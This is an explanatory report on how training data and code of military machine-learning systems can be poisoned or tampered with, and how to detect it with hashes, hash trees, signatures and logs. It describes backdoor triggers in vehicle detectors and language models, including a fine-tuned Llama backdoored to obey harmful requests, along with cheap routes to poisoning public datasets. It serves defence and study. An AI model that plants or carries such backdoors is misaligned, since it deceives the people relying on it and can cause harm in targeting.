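# Detecting tampering with the training data and code of military machine-learning systems

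## How a military machine-learning system is built, and who could tamper with it

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles in aerial images, plan supply and help choose targets. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military uses one such system, the Maven Smart System, to help make targeting decisions in the Iran conflict.

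Because machine-learning systems learn from examples, they are open to an attack that older software did not face. An attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of four countries, is based on this premise. Tampering here means any deliberate, unauthorised change to the data, code, settings or model file of such a system. In data poisoning, one form of tampering, the attacker alters the training data, or plants material that developers will later collect, to change what the model learns.

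### How altered examples produce altered behaviour

The running example is a detector that finds vehicles in drone images. Its developers train it on 100,000 labelled images, each showing one vehicle, and 20,000 of the images are labelled "military truck". They retrain it every quarter as new images arrive. An adversary has inserted 250 tampered images into the set. Each shows a civilian lorry with an orange square on its roof and is falsely labelled "military truck". The tampered images make up one in 400 of the whole set and one in 80 of the images with that label. These numbers are assumed for illustration and do not describe any real programme.

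The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, software runs an image through the formula, compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. It then works out which small shift in each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those shifts and moves on to further images, usually passing through the whole set many times. In symbols:

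L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label, f for the model's output, ℓ for the loss on one image and n for the number of images. The term ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the average loss rises with each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in either line depends on whether a label is true. For the vehicle detector, the average loss splits into two parts:

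L(θ) = 0.9975 × L_clean(θ) + 0.0025 × L_tampered(θ)

A weight of 0.0025 is more or less negligible for ordinary vehicles, but not for lorries with orange squares, because the clean images contain none. No clean example contradicts the link between the square and the label "military truck", so the parameters can shift to fit the tampered images while still fitting the clean ones almost as well. Only experiments can determine how many tampered images an attacker needs for this.

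If the attack works, the detector has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, here the square. The detector classifies ordinary lorries correctly but reports a lorry marked with the square as a military truck. The enemy can then paint squares on civilian lorries to draw fire onto them. With the labels reversed, the same method would hide real military trucks.

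An attack on the training data leaves the training code working as its programmers intended, so a reviewer could read every line without finding a fault. A 2022 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, describes one such attack, which students at Texas A&M investigated. Some of a self-driving car's training images of stop signs carry a faint pixel pattern, and the car later brakes at a speed-limit sign to which someone has added the same pattern. According to the article, conventional malware protection could not detect the attack because the tampering was in the dataset.

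### Who has access

What tamperers can change depends on their access. A stranger with no access can only leave material where developers may pick it up. A data or labelling supplier delivers images or labels under contract. A software supplier provides the code libraries, cloud service or ready-made model that developers build on. An insider works for the programme and has legitimate access to its files, while an intruder has stolen such access or bypassed the controls on it.

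Any of these people may be acting for somebody else. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts states, state-aligned groups, criminals and commercial competitors among the plausible sponsors. It also points out that an operation may succeed without breaching a classified system, by leaving corrupted material where a future system is likely to ingest it.

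### The pipeline, from collection to retraining

The training pipeline is the sequence of collecting, labelling, storing and processing data, training a model, testing it, releasing it and retraining it.

Data collection is the stage most open to outsiders. The developers of the vehicle detector might combine their own drone images with commercial satellite pictures and public datasets. Many large public image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a listed domain after its registration lapses can control what later users download from it. NSA estimates that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can also make an edit shortly before a snapshot and have it copied before other editors notice. According to an analysis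 that NSA cites, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These figures are for web-scale collections, and would not apply to a programme that trains only on its own drone footage unless it started from a model that somebody else had trained on such a collection.

At the labelling stage, people mark and name the vehicle in each image. Developers often hire a contractor for this work. A single annotator, or anyone who had taken over the annotator's account, could enter 250 false labels during normal work without changing the images. Annotators and suppliers can also alter the metadata that developers rely on to choose images, such as the recorded time, place and sensor.

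Once the data is in storage, the main threat is from insiders and intruders with write access. They can add, replace or delete files, and change the scripts that crop images, remove duplicates and divide the collection into a training set and a test set. The division matters because if some of the falsely labelled lorries end up in the test set, a model that has learned the backdoor will score higher.

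Developers usually begin training with a pretrained model, which another organisation has already trained on a large general dataset, and adjust it with their own images. This step is called fine-tuning. Any backdoor in the pretrained model may remain after fine-tuning. At this stage, an insider or whoever maintains the software could also change the code libraries, the settings or the list of files to include in training.

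Testers then run the model on images that were not used in training. Someone with access to this stage could swap the test images or edit the scores, but an attacker may not need to, since a test set without orange squares will not trigger the backdoor. At release, the parameters are sent as a file to the drones or ground stations. Anyone who can replace that file in transit could tamper with the model without access to any earlier stage.

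Retraining repeats the whole sequence. New images and operators' corrections come back from the field every quarter, giving an adversary four new chances a year to tamper with the system. NSA therefore advises verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. If developers save work by having the current model suggest labels for the new images, a backdoored detector will suggest "military truck" for every marked lorry, and a hurried annotator may accept the label.

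### Tampering, evasion and honest error

A model can give a wrong output in the field even if nobody has tampered with the pipeline. In an evasion attack, the adversary crafts an input that fools an honestly trained model. This can look identical to poisoning to the operator, since in both cases an odd marking produces a wrong answer. A poisoner picks a marking and gets the model to learn it, whereas an evader searches for a marking that already fools the finished model. Records of the training data can contain evidence of poisoning but not of evasion, which leaves the data unchanged.

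The *Proceedings* article confuses poisoning with evasion. Its stop-sign scenario is a case of poisoning, but its real-world examples are a Google image classifier that mistook turtles for rifles and a Tesla that a Chinese firm induced to drive into oncoming traffic. Both were evasion attacks. Researchers had designed the turtle's surface to fool a trained classifier, and the Chinese team had put markings on the road. Neither group altered training data, so neither case is evidence that poisoning occurs in practice. Hershkovitz offers four cases that are more relevant, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour users changed in 2016 through what they wrote to it. None of the four involved a weapon or a military sensor.

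Investigators also have to rule out honest error. Annotators mistake one truck for another, and sensors fail. Incoming data also changes over time for ordinary reasons, such as a new season, sensor or theatre, which is called data drift. Serious consequences do not prove an attack. Homeland Security News Wire describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, drawing on signals intelligence and open sources, led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account contains no evidence of tampering.

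NSA's rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning is that gradual change makes drift more likely, and abrupt, dramatic change makes an attack more likely. The speed of the change is weak evidence either way. One of NSA's own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. Attacks can also be gradual. The *Proceedings* article mentions "boiling frog" attacks, in which the attacker increases the poisoning in steps too small to stand out. A backdoor like the orange square may cause no visible change in performance until someone uses the trigger.

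### What is particular to military systems

Military data is scarce, and much of it is classified. There are few photographs of an enemy's newest truck, for example, and the people who hold them may be unable to share them. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which the US deputy secretary of war complained that outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Scarcity leaves the defender with fewer independent images for comparison, and classification reduces the number of people allowed to examine the data.

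It also pushes developers towards open datasets and pretrained models. The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman runs open-source models on its own air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. The air gap keeps the company's secrets from leaking, but it doesn't protect against any backdoor that was already in a model when the company downloaded it.

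Contractors work on almost every stage. Until this year's dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, Anthropic's Claude was among the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Claude got there through a deal with Palantir, which provided the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which provided the cloud. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced a similar arrangement, in which CoreWeave's AI cloud will run inside data centres accredited for secret work (Constantin, 2026). Each firm involved has its own staff, suppliers and networks. When several programmes use one supplier's dataset, tampering with that dataset can affect all of them.

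A military target also has some control over what the sensors see, which is rarely a concern for makers of, say, medical software. For example, an enemy could paint orange squares on its real trucks while drones are gathering images for the next quarterly retraining. Annotators would correctly label those trucks "military truck", and the detector might learn to associate the square with the label. The enemy could then clean its trucks and paint the squares on civilian lorries, so that the detector misses the trucks and flags the lorries. This attack doesn't require breaking into any system or falsifying any labels. It is uncertain whether it would work on a given detector, because the trucks have many other features the detector can learn from.

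Finally, the failure may first appear in combat. Hershkovitz treats dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or a particular trigger, as a separate problem because it lets an adversary prepare an attack long before it is needed. Peacetime exercises are unlikely to include the trigger, such as a specific marking on a lorry's roof.

### The 2026 plans to train on classified data

So far, commercial language models have mostly been used to answer questions about classified material without being trained on it. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data (the story is excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*). According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans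 to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Trials with unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery would come first. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes fine-tuning in the same order, first on unclassified military text and then on curated classified libraries, inside an air-gapped system.

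By early October 2026 there was no public sign that such training had begun. In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but its release describes deploying their products on classified networks and does not mention training. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described several vendors' models in use on classified systems, and it did not mention training on the data there either. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT handles sensitive but unclassified information and will not use it to train OpenAI's models.

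*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes contracts that Biddle (2026) obtained through a lawsuit. They provide for a two-way exchange of information between the military and four AI companies. OpenAI's expanded agreement refers to "mission-focused" models, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, but the government has blacked out significant sections of the agreement.

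If the plan goes ahead, the knowledge needed to search for tampering will be split between the company and the Pentagon. The company knows how it built the original model but will rarely see the classified data, which the Pentagon holds.

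## What tampering does to a model and how much of it is needed

The number of examples an attacker must tamper with depends mostly on the goal. Making a detector worse at everything takes a great many. Making it wrong about one object, or wrong only when a trigger appears, may take a few hundred, and the usual test scores will hardly change.

### The main kinds of poisoning

The crudest kind uses wrong labels to lower the model's accuracy. Suppose the vehicle detector's training set contains 20,000 real military trucks, and a corrupt annotator labels 250 of them "civilian lorry". For each truck, the detector outputs a probability q that it is military. If a share p of the labels on similar-looking trucks is wrong, the average loss on those trucks, under the loss function that most classifiers use, is

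L(q) = −(1 − p) log q − p log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 1 − p. Here p is 250/20,000, or 0.0125, so training pushes q towards 0.9875 and the detector still reports a military truck. On this simplified account, the answer flips only when more than half the labels on similar-looking images are wrong. Real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that networks tolerate a great deal of random label error. An attacker who adds enough wrong labels will lower the score on any correctly labelled test set. Ordinary testing therefore catches this kind of poisoning, although testers may blame the low score on careless labelling.

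The same formula applies to the 250 lorries with orange squares. If the model treats marked lorries as a separate group, p is 1 for that group, and training pushes the detector towards the wrong answer for every marked lorry. The share of wrong labels among images that the model treats as alike matters much more than the share in the whole dataset.

Poisoning can also aim at a single target, such as one particular ship, without using a trigger. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In their own copy they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, left the captions unchanged and trained a model that matches images with text. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen image the specific wrong label the researchers wanted. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of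 the time. An accuracy test would almost certainly miss such an attack, because one extra error in a test set of 10,000 images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the target may not be in the set. Attacks on broader targets are easier to spot. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoDetect* that testers will notice if a detector fails completely on one class of object.

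A backdoor lets the attacker affect a whole class of objects without that risk, because the errors appear only with the trigger. Researchers therefore report at least two numbers for a backdoored model: its accuracy on clean inputs, which is all an ordinary accuracy test measures, and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Some add the accuracy on inputs with a similar but different trigger, to show how precisely the model has learned the intended one. A well-made backdoor scores high on all three.

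In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct and the attacker changes only the images. The attacker might add a faint pattern to pictures of real military trucks, so that the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a truck, and later put the pattern on something else. An enemy who paints squares on its real trucks before a quarterly retraining is attempting this physically. Another method alters pictures of one class so that, inside the network, they resemble a chosen target from another class, while a person sees nothing odd. The term refers to the method, so a clean-label attack can plant a backdoor or aim at a single target. In both cases the accuracy test looks normal, and annotators who recheck the labels will find them correct. Liezenga and colleagues note that it is difficult for the attacker to hide the changes from people while keeping them effective. They also doubt that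 an enemy could insert invisible noise into a military programme's images, given the security around its data and cameras. They consider a visible patch more plausible, because someone can print it and carry it into the field.

### A backdoor attack on military vehicle detectors

Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried such a patch on two widely used object detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10. They collected 1,456 images from public sources, showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used them to fine-tune both detectors for 30 passes through the training data. Before training, they pasted a small coloured patch into the top-left corner of some of the images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They repeated the experiment with nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels square. The attack, a modified version of a published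 method called BadDet, succeeds if the patch makes the detector report cars and tanks as military trucks.

They measured performance on clean images with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the detector's reports that are right) and recall R (the share of real objects that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The ranges below cover the nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Poisoned share of training images | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
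|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

Even with 40% of the images poisoned, the attack works only about half the time at best, and the F1 score falls by 18 to 32 points, which any test on correctly labelled images would reveal. At 20%, the score falls by at most seven points, which a programme's staff might blame on difficult data, but the attack succeeds no more than one time in ten. Anyone who opened a few dozen of the training images would also probably see several false labels.

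Even these success rates overstate the backdoor's effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors also mistook cars and tanks for trucks in clean images, often at least as frequently as in patched ones. The effect of a backdoor is the difference between those two error rates, which here was often close to zero. The detectors had mostly learned from the false labels to label some cars and tanks as trucks, with or without a patch. The researchers leave open how much of the misclassification the patch caused.

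Success also varied widely with patch size, with no clear trend. An attacker would have had to find an effective size by trial and error on the defender's own data and model, which a real adversary presumably would not have. On two large civilian datasets, the original BadDet attack had reached success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% against YOLOv3 with 30% of the images poisoned. The weaker result on military vehicles may be due to the small dataset as much as to the subject. Most of the pictures were taken from the ground, and the vehicles are large in the frame, unlike those in drone images. The researchers also added the patches digitally, so the experiment doesn't show how a printed patch would perform in rain or at an angle.

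### The 250-document result

A month later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and two universities, published a result that seems to point the other way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

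The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The models got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, except for some of the smaller ones, which got half or double that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

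The team measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text of T tokens is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the next token is as hard to guess as one drawn at random from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

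In a second experiment they taught a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack success rate approached 100% but declined slowly when training continued on clean text. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, so that it would obey harmful requests with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one.

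Some retellings claim more than the experiments showed. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* says attackers need only post 250 documents online to put a backdoor in a language model of any size. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether posted documents would get through a developer's collection and filtering. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive.

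### Why the two results differ

One experiment had to poison 40% of the data for the attack to succeed half the time, while the other had to poison less than 0.001%. The absolute numbers of poisoned samples are much closer. At a 20% poisoning rate, Liezenga and colleagues poisoned fewer than 300 images, since 20% of all 1,456 images is 291 and the training set contained only some of them. The experiments differed mainly in the amount of clean data, which was roughly a thousand images in one and up to 260 billion tokens in the other.

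The small amount of clean data accounts for much of the visible damage to the vehicle detectors. When 40% of the images carry false labels, roughly 40% of the cars and tanks are labelled "military truck". If the model ignores the patch, the formula for wrong labels gives q = 0.6 for the correct answer, which is low enough that errors on clean images are bound to be common. In the language models' training data, gibberish followed the trigger and normal text followed everything else, so a model could learn both without conflict.

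The trigger is a likely reason why the patch had so little effect, which scarce clean data does not explain. A phrase reaches a language model as the same tokens every time, right before the text it should change. The patch was partly transparent, small and in the corner of the picture, often far from the vehicle whose label it was supposed to change. The detector's task was also harder, because it had to find a vehicle, draw a box around it and give it one particular wrong name, while any nonsense counts as gibberish. Finally, Souly and colleagues averaged the rise in perplexity over 300 prompts in their main experiment, and an average can pass the threshold even if the trigger fails on some prompts. The measure cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the switch to German was measured by counting individual outputs and still succeeded almost every time.

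The two studies suggest different outcomes for the vehicle detector with 250 tampered images among 100,000. If detectors behave like language models, the 99,750 clean images offer little protection. If TNO's trouble with its patch is typical of detectors, 250 images may achieve nothing. The LAION experiment shows that a tiny share of poisoned images can affect an image model, but its goal was to change the label of one known picture, which is easier than making a marking work on any lorry. A programme could find out how vulnerable its own detector is by training it on a poisoned copy of the training set and measuring the result.

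Neither study tested a system in service. A fielded detector works from the images of a particular camera, in which a trigger appears at changing distances and in changing light, and an operator may compare its output with other sensors. A language model in a headquarters has had further training and often runs behind filters. These conditions could weaken a backdoor, but neither study measured their effect.

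### How outsiders reach public datasets

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of a public dataset an outsider could alter by buying expired web domains or by editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot.

Buying domains that host the images is called split-view poisoning, because people who download from a list of image addresses see different content from what its compilers saw. As in the LAION simulation, the attacker controls the images but not the captions, which come with the list.

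At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset in the study. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M, about 200,000, or 0.10% of those in COYO-700M, about 750,000. The study's attack on a single image needed 1,000 images. Older datasets were more vulnerable, and FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity faces, had at least 0.61% of its images on domains within the same $1,000 budget. But even COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on domains within that budget on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken almost a year and some of the earliest domains had already lapsed.

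To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To check whether somebody had already used the method, they also searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

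A Wikipedia snapshot copies the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Editors reverse most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversals come more than an hour after the edit. The attacker's problem is timing. An edit that comes too early gets reversed before the copy, and one that comes too late misses it. The share of edits that survive is therefore

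A = average over all articles of (1 − r) × s

where r is the chance that an editor reverses the change before the copy, and s is 1 if the edit comes in time and 0 if it doesn't. With the best timing A came to 0.065, which is the source of the 6.5% that NSA cites. The median for the other language editions in the study was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. The calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to block accounts, so nobody could in practice alter anything like 6.5% of the encyclopedia. However, the English edition has millions of articles, and an attacker who needs 250 documents needs only a tiny fraction of that share.

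These figures are from 2022 and 2023, and buying domains has since become less effective. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The most popular download tool can check these hashes, but this protects only users who switch the check on. Three newer collections that the researchers examined after their first publication had no hashes.

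Both methods matter to armed forces because, according to Liezenga and colleagues, developing a military detector without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. The Pentagon also uses its GenAI.mil platform to give staff commercial language models whose training data includes public web text.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence language models by flooding the web. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the number of sites at about 150. They only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. McKenzie Sadeghi, who led an audit of the network's influence for the ratings company NewsGuard, credits the research group American Sunlight Project with finding that the network has 182 domains and puts out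 about 3.6 million articles a year.

Members of that group call the activity "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. They infer its purpose because the sites repeat each other endlessly and seem to offer little to human readers, though even they write only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

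Measurements of the effect differ. In March 2025 Sadeghi and a colleague at NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about one in three responses. Researchers in Manchester and Bern later gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary of the study from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). With so few prompts, the result depends heavily on which stories the researchers choose, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one, but it does show that one in three is not a general rate.

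A more basic problem is that neither figure measures poisoning. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so a chatbot can repeat an article that was never in its training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) states that the articles entered training data, but an audit of answers can't establish that. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models* describes a much larger audit, with 10,000 automated prompts, but that audit checks for the network's articles among the search results that chatbots use. To detect an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off web search and compare models trained before and after the network grew. An intelligence analyst whose assistant quotes a Pravda site has been misled whether the article came from a web search or from training data, but only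 poisoned training data would leave the model compromised after someone blocked the site.

### The public record of military cases

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a military system in service. Hershkovitz presents four cases, none of them military. Two of them, the chatbot Tay and the Pravda network, were attacks, and the other two were research. His example of manipulated Wikipedia and LAION data comes from Carlini and colleagues, who edited no Wikipedia pages and poisoned no public dataset. The other research case is a 2018 study on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, discusses how attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability, but its published summary mentions no past case.

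How much this silence means depends on how likely a real case would be to become public. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(no public case | poisoning has occurred) / P(no public case | it has not)

Suppose, for illustration, that each successful poisoning has a 10% chance of becoming known. If there had been one attack, the chance of hearing nothing about it would be 0.9, so someone who had put the probability of such an attack at 20% should lower it only to about 18%. If there had been 20 independent attacks, the chance of hearing nothing about any of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The absence of known cases is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread poisoning than against a few isolated operations.

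Few cases of tampering are likely to come to light. A backdoor causes no failure to investigate until it is triggered, and even then the failure can look like an ordinary mistake. A military that found tampering would have good reason to classify the discovery, and the attacker would want to keep the method secret for later use. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on a West Point website, urges the United States to poison its adversaries' AI systems through covert action.

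Poisoning may also be rare because it is seldom worth the trouble. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from the US Defense Department's AI. They judged many of them infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. They also noted that older techniques for hiding things remain available. The study predates the Pentagon's adoption of commercial language models, so it does not cover the route into military systems that these models give outsiders.

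## Recording the data and checking that it has not changed

Tampering is easiest to detect when it happens after a programme has accepted its data, because the defender can compare the files with a signed record, called the baseline, from the day of acceptance. To make the baseline, the programme fixes a version of the dataset, hashes every item, combines the hashes into a single value and signs it. The programme then stores the value where the people who edit the data cannot reach it, and checks the dataset against it before every training run.

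### Fixing a version and hashing the items

The programme makes a read-only copy of the dataset and gives it a version number. Later corrections go into the next version, because if annotators kept editing the same files, nobody could distinguish tampering from routine edits.

Software then computes a cryptographic hash of every item. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, and the same file always produces the same code. The probability that an altered file matches the original's code by chance is roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a match deliberately.

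Older hash functions such as MD5 are weaker. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents a poisoning attack on image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. The known practical attacks on MD5 require the attacker to prepare both files in advance. A supplier is well placed to do this, since it could deliver a clean image for inspection and later swap in a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash.

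The hash has to cover more than the picture. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, gives a formula for a dataset of vehicle sounds that ties each recording to its identifier and label. With metadata added, the version for the vehicle detector is

leafᵢ = H(idᵢ ‖ labelᵢ ‖ metadataᵢ ‖ H(imageᵢ))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". The format needs to be fixed too. Without separators, identifier 12 with label 3 and identifier 1 with label 23 both give "123". *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that a customer has outsourced, therefore hashes a "canonical serialization", meaning that every computer writes the data out in exactly the same way. It also records the order of the data, the preprocessing and the random seeds, which are the starting values for the random choices made during training. For the vehicle detector, the baseline should include the lists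 that assign images to the training set and the test set.

### Combining the hashes in a tree

A hash tree reduces the 100,000 item hashes to one hash, called the root. Software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only the root remains.

An example with four images shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic short, the item hashes are arbitrary three-digit numbers, and the rule for combining two hashes is to add 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and keep the last three digits. A rule this simple would offer no security. Somebody changes the label of image 3 from "civilian lorry" to "military truck", which changes that item's hash from 358 to 521.

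| | Accepted version | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 412 | 412 |
| Image 2 | 907 | 907 |
| Image 3 | 358 | 521 |
| Image 4 | 663 | 663 |
| Images 1 and 2 combined | 585 | 585 |
| Images 3 and 4 combined | 715 | 204 |
| Root | 760 | 183 |

The root no longer matches the signed one, so something has changed. To find the change, the checker works down the tree, comparing each value with a saved copy. The value for images 1 and 2 still matches, so neither has changed. The value for images 3 and 4 doesn't match, and of those two only image 3 has a new hash. This search requires a saved copy of the whole tree, because the root alone can't show where the change is. The copy needs no special protection, since anyone can recombine its item hashes and check whether they give the signed root.

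For 100,000 images, the tree has 17 levels of combination, because 2¹⁷ is the first power of two above 100,000. A checker looking for many changes can compare the old and new lists of item hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, each list takes up 3.2 megabytes.

The tree also lets an investigator confirm that one image belonged to the accepted version without seeing the others, which is useful when the data is classified. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, sets out the calculation. The investigator starts with the item's hash a₀ and combines it with its neighbour b₀ in the tree, then combines the result with the next neighbour, and so on:

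a₁ = H(a₀ ‖ b₀), a₂ = H(a₁ ‖ b₁), …, a₁₇ = root

The 17 neighbouring hashes take up 544 bytes.

Checking only individual hashes would miss deletions and copies. If an intruder deleted 500 images, or copied one image 100 times under new identifiers, every remaining original would still match its hash. The root would change, because it depends on the complete list.

### Signing the root

Anyone who can change both the data and the stored root can compute a new root that fits the tampered data. A digital signature prevents this. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one for everybody else:

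signature = Sign(private key, root)

Verify(public key, root, signature) = valid or invalid

Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a different root. The checker also has to know whose public key it is, so a trusted authority issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to a particular person or office. An intruder who replaced the public key on the training computer with their own could get a forged baseline accepted, so the public key also needs protection.

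NSA advises using signature schemes that a quantum computer could not break. Dahme explains that an adversary could collect signed records now and forge altered ones once a quantum computer can break the signatures, and that a dataset's records may be needed as evidence of a model's history for a decade or more. An independent log would limit the damage, because a forger who could produce valid signatures still could not insert an entry into a log that someone else had kept for years.

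### Append-only logs and provenance records

A valid signature doesn't prove that a version is current. An attacker could restore last year's dataset, complete with errors that annotators have since corrected, and its signature would still be valid. The programme therefore enters each new root in an append-only log, to which people can add entries but in which they can't change old ones. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry:

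entryₖ = H(entryₖ₋₁ ‖ rootₖ ‖ dateₖ ‖ signerₖ)

Changing an old entry would change every later one. Someone who controlled the entire log could recompute them all, so an outside party has to hold a copy of the latest entry. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) similarly notes that an operator can edit or regenerate ordinary training logs afterwards without leaving evidence. Its system, FG-Trac, places the root of each batch of log entries on a blockchain, a log that many computers copy. A military programme could instead give each root to an inspector's office. The office would not need access to the images, and the root reveals practically nothing about them.

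Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for web-scale datasets, modelled on the logs used for website certificates. It would stop a compromised maintainer from secretly sending different versions to different customers. Military programmes that buy the same dataset could get some of this protection by comparing the root hashes of their copies.

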